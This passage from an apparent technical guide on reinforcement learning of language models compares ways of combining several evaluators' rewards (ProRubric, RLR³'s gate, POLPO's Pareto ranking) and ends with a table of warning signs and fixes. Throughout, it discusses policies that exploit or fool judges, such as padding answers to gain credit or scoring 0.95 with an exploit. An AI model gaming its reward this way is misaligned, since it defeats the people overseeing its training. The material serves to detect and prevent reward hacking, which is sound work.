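| ProRubric with partial credit for a group | 36.3 | 35.1 |
| ProRubric with a single group | 36.9 | 33.5 |
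| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

ProRubric recovers more than a third of the lost appropriateness without lowering coverage, but appropriateness remains well below the untrained model's. Partial credit did about as well as the strict all-or-nothing rule. The improvement comes from no longer having the judge score each criterion separately and add up the scores. Merging all the criteria into one group lowers coverage somewhat, probably because about two-thirds of the sampled groups of responses then got identical rewards, which gave the policy no training signal.

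The remaining gap probably arises because ProRubric still sums credit across groups, so extra material can still earn credit. The trained model's answers grew from about 3,000 to 9,800 characters. The method also did worse than the weighted sum on a benchmark of research questions, where covering many points is part of the goal. Joint satisfaction therefore suits requirements that a response must meet together, but is a poor choice for optional merits.

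RLR³ uses a gate instead. Each criterion is either essential or additional. The reward is zero if a response fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two, and otherwise it is the weighted sum of the scores on all criteria. Yu and colleagues trained a model on three collections of questions about images, and its average over 15 benchmarks was 0.8 to 1.7 points higher than with ordinary verifier rewards. RLR³ also changes how the criteria are checked, so these gains don't measure the effect of the gate alone.

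### Ranking responses without adding scores

Pareto ranking avoids trading one score against another. One response dominates another if it scores at least as high with every evaluator and higher with at least one. In the running example, the good response dominates the mediocre one. The exploit neither dominates nor is dominated by either of them, so it gets no credit for its score of 0.95.

POLPO, the method of Yamashita and colleagues, trains directly on these comparisons. Like DPO, it scores each response by its log-probability under the model being trained minus its log-probability under a reference policy. These scores determine a probability for every complete ranking of the group, and training raises the total probability of all rankings that agree with the known comparisons. A response with no known comparison drops out of the formula, so training would not directly reinforce or discourage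 the exploit.

In a small programming task, the policy had to assemble a program that handles 60 inputs correctly, including multiples of 3, of 11 and of both. After 153,600 attempts, policies trained on the share of inputs handled correctly got 98% of them right on average, but had only a 0.03% chance of correctly handling 33, a multiple of both 3 and 11. Policies trained with POLPO almost always handled all 60 inputs correctly after about 100,000 attempts.

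The advantage was smaller on ordinary programming problems. The small Qwen model passed all tests on 44.7% of the Python problems when trained with POLPO, compared with 42.5% when the reward was the share of tests passed and 41.5% when the reward was given only for passing every test. With dominance in the usual GRPO update, the model reached just 40.5%, so the ranking formula matters as well as the comparisons.

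Dominance becomes rarer as the number of evaluators grows. If J evaluators rank two responses independently and at random, the probability that one dominates the other is only 2/2^J. With five evaluators, a group of eight responses has 28 pairs, and on average fewer than two of them give a comparison. With ten evaluators, most groups give none. Fine-grained, noisy scores make this worse because one small error can hide a real improvement.

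Pareto ranking also doesn't correct a fooled judge's scores. If two exploits get the same score from the strict judge, the one that gets a higher score from the lenient judge dominates the other, and a response that fools every judge dominates most of the group. The experiments used program tests and automatic checks of whether responses followed instructions, so they don't show how well the method works with judges that a policy can persuade.

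### Changing the rule during a run

A new rule works only if better responses still appear in the samples. If 99% of a policy's responses are exploits, a group of eight includes a response that isn't an exploit only about 8% of the time. In the other groups, the new rule has almost nothing to compare. It is usually better to return to a checkpoint from before the exploit spread and continue training with the new rule. The table matches the warning signs from the previous section with the changes that address them.

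| Warning sign | Likely cause | Change |
|---|---|---|
| One evaluator's weight rises on every topic while the reference measure falls | The policy exploits that evaluator | Fixed, equal weights |
| One evaluator's weight rises only in its specialty, and the reference measure rises too | Real expertise | Keep the extra weight, but let the prompt set it |
| Every evaluator's score rises while the reference measure falls | Shared error | Different evaluators or known answers, since reweighting won't help |
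| The same evaluator decides nearly every reward from the first step | Mismatched scales | Calibration on saved responses |
| The total score rises while responses fail an essential requirement more often | Other scores make up for the failure | A gate or a group that must hold jointly |
| Most groups of responses get identical rewards | The rule is too strict | Partial credit, or the mean instead of the minimum |
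| Judges disagree about more and more responses | Unclear without a reference measure | Leave those responses out of the update, as RaRE does, and have experts grade a sample |
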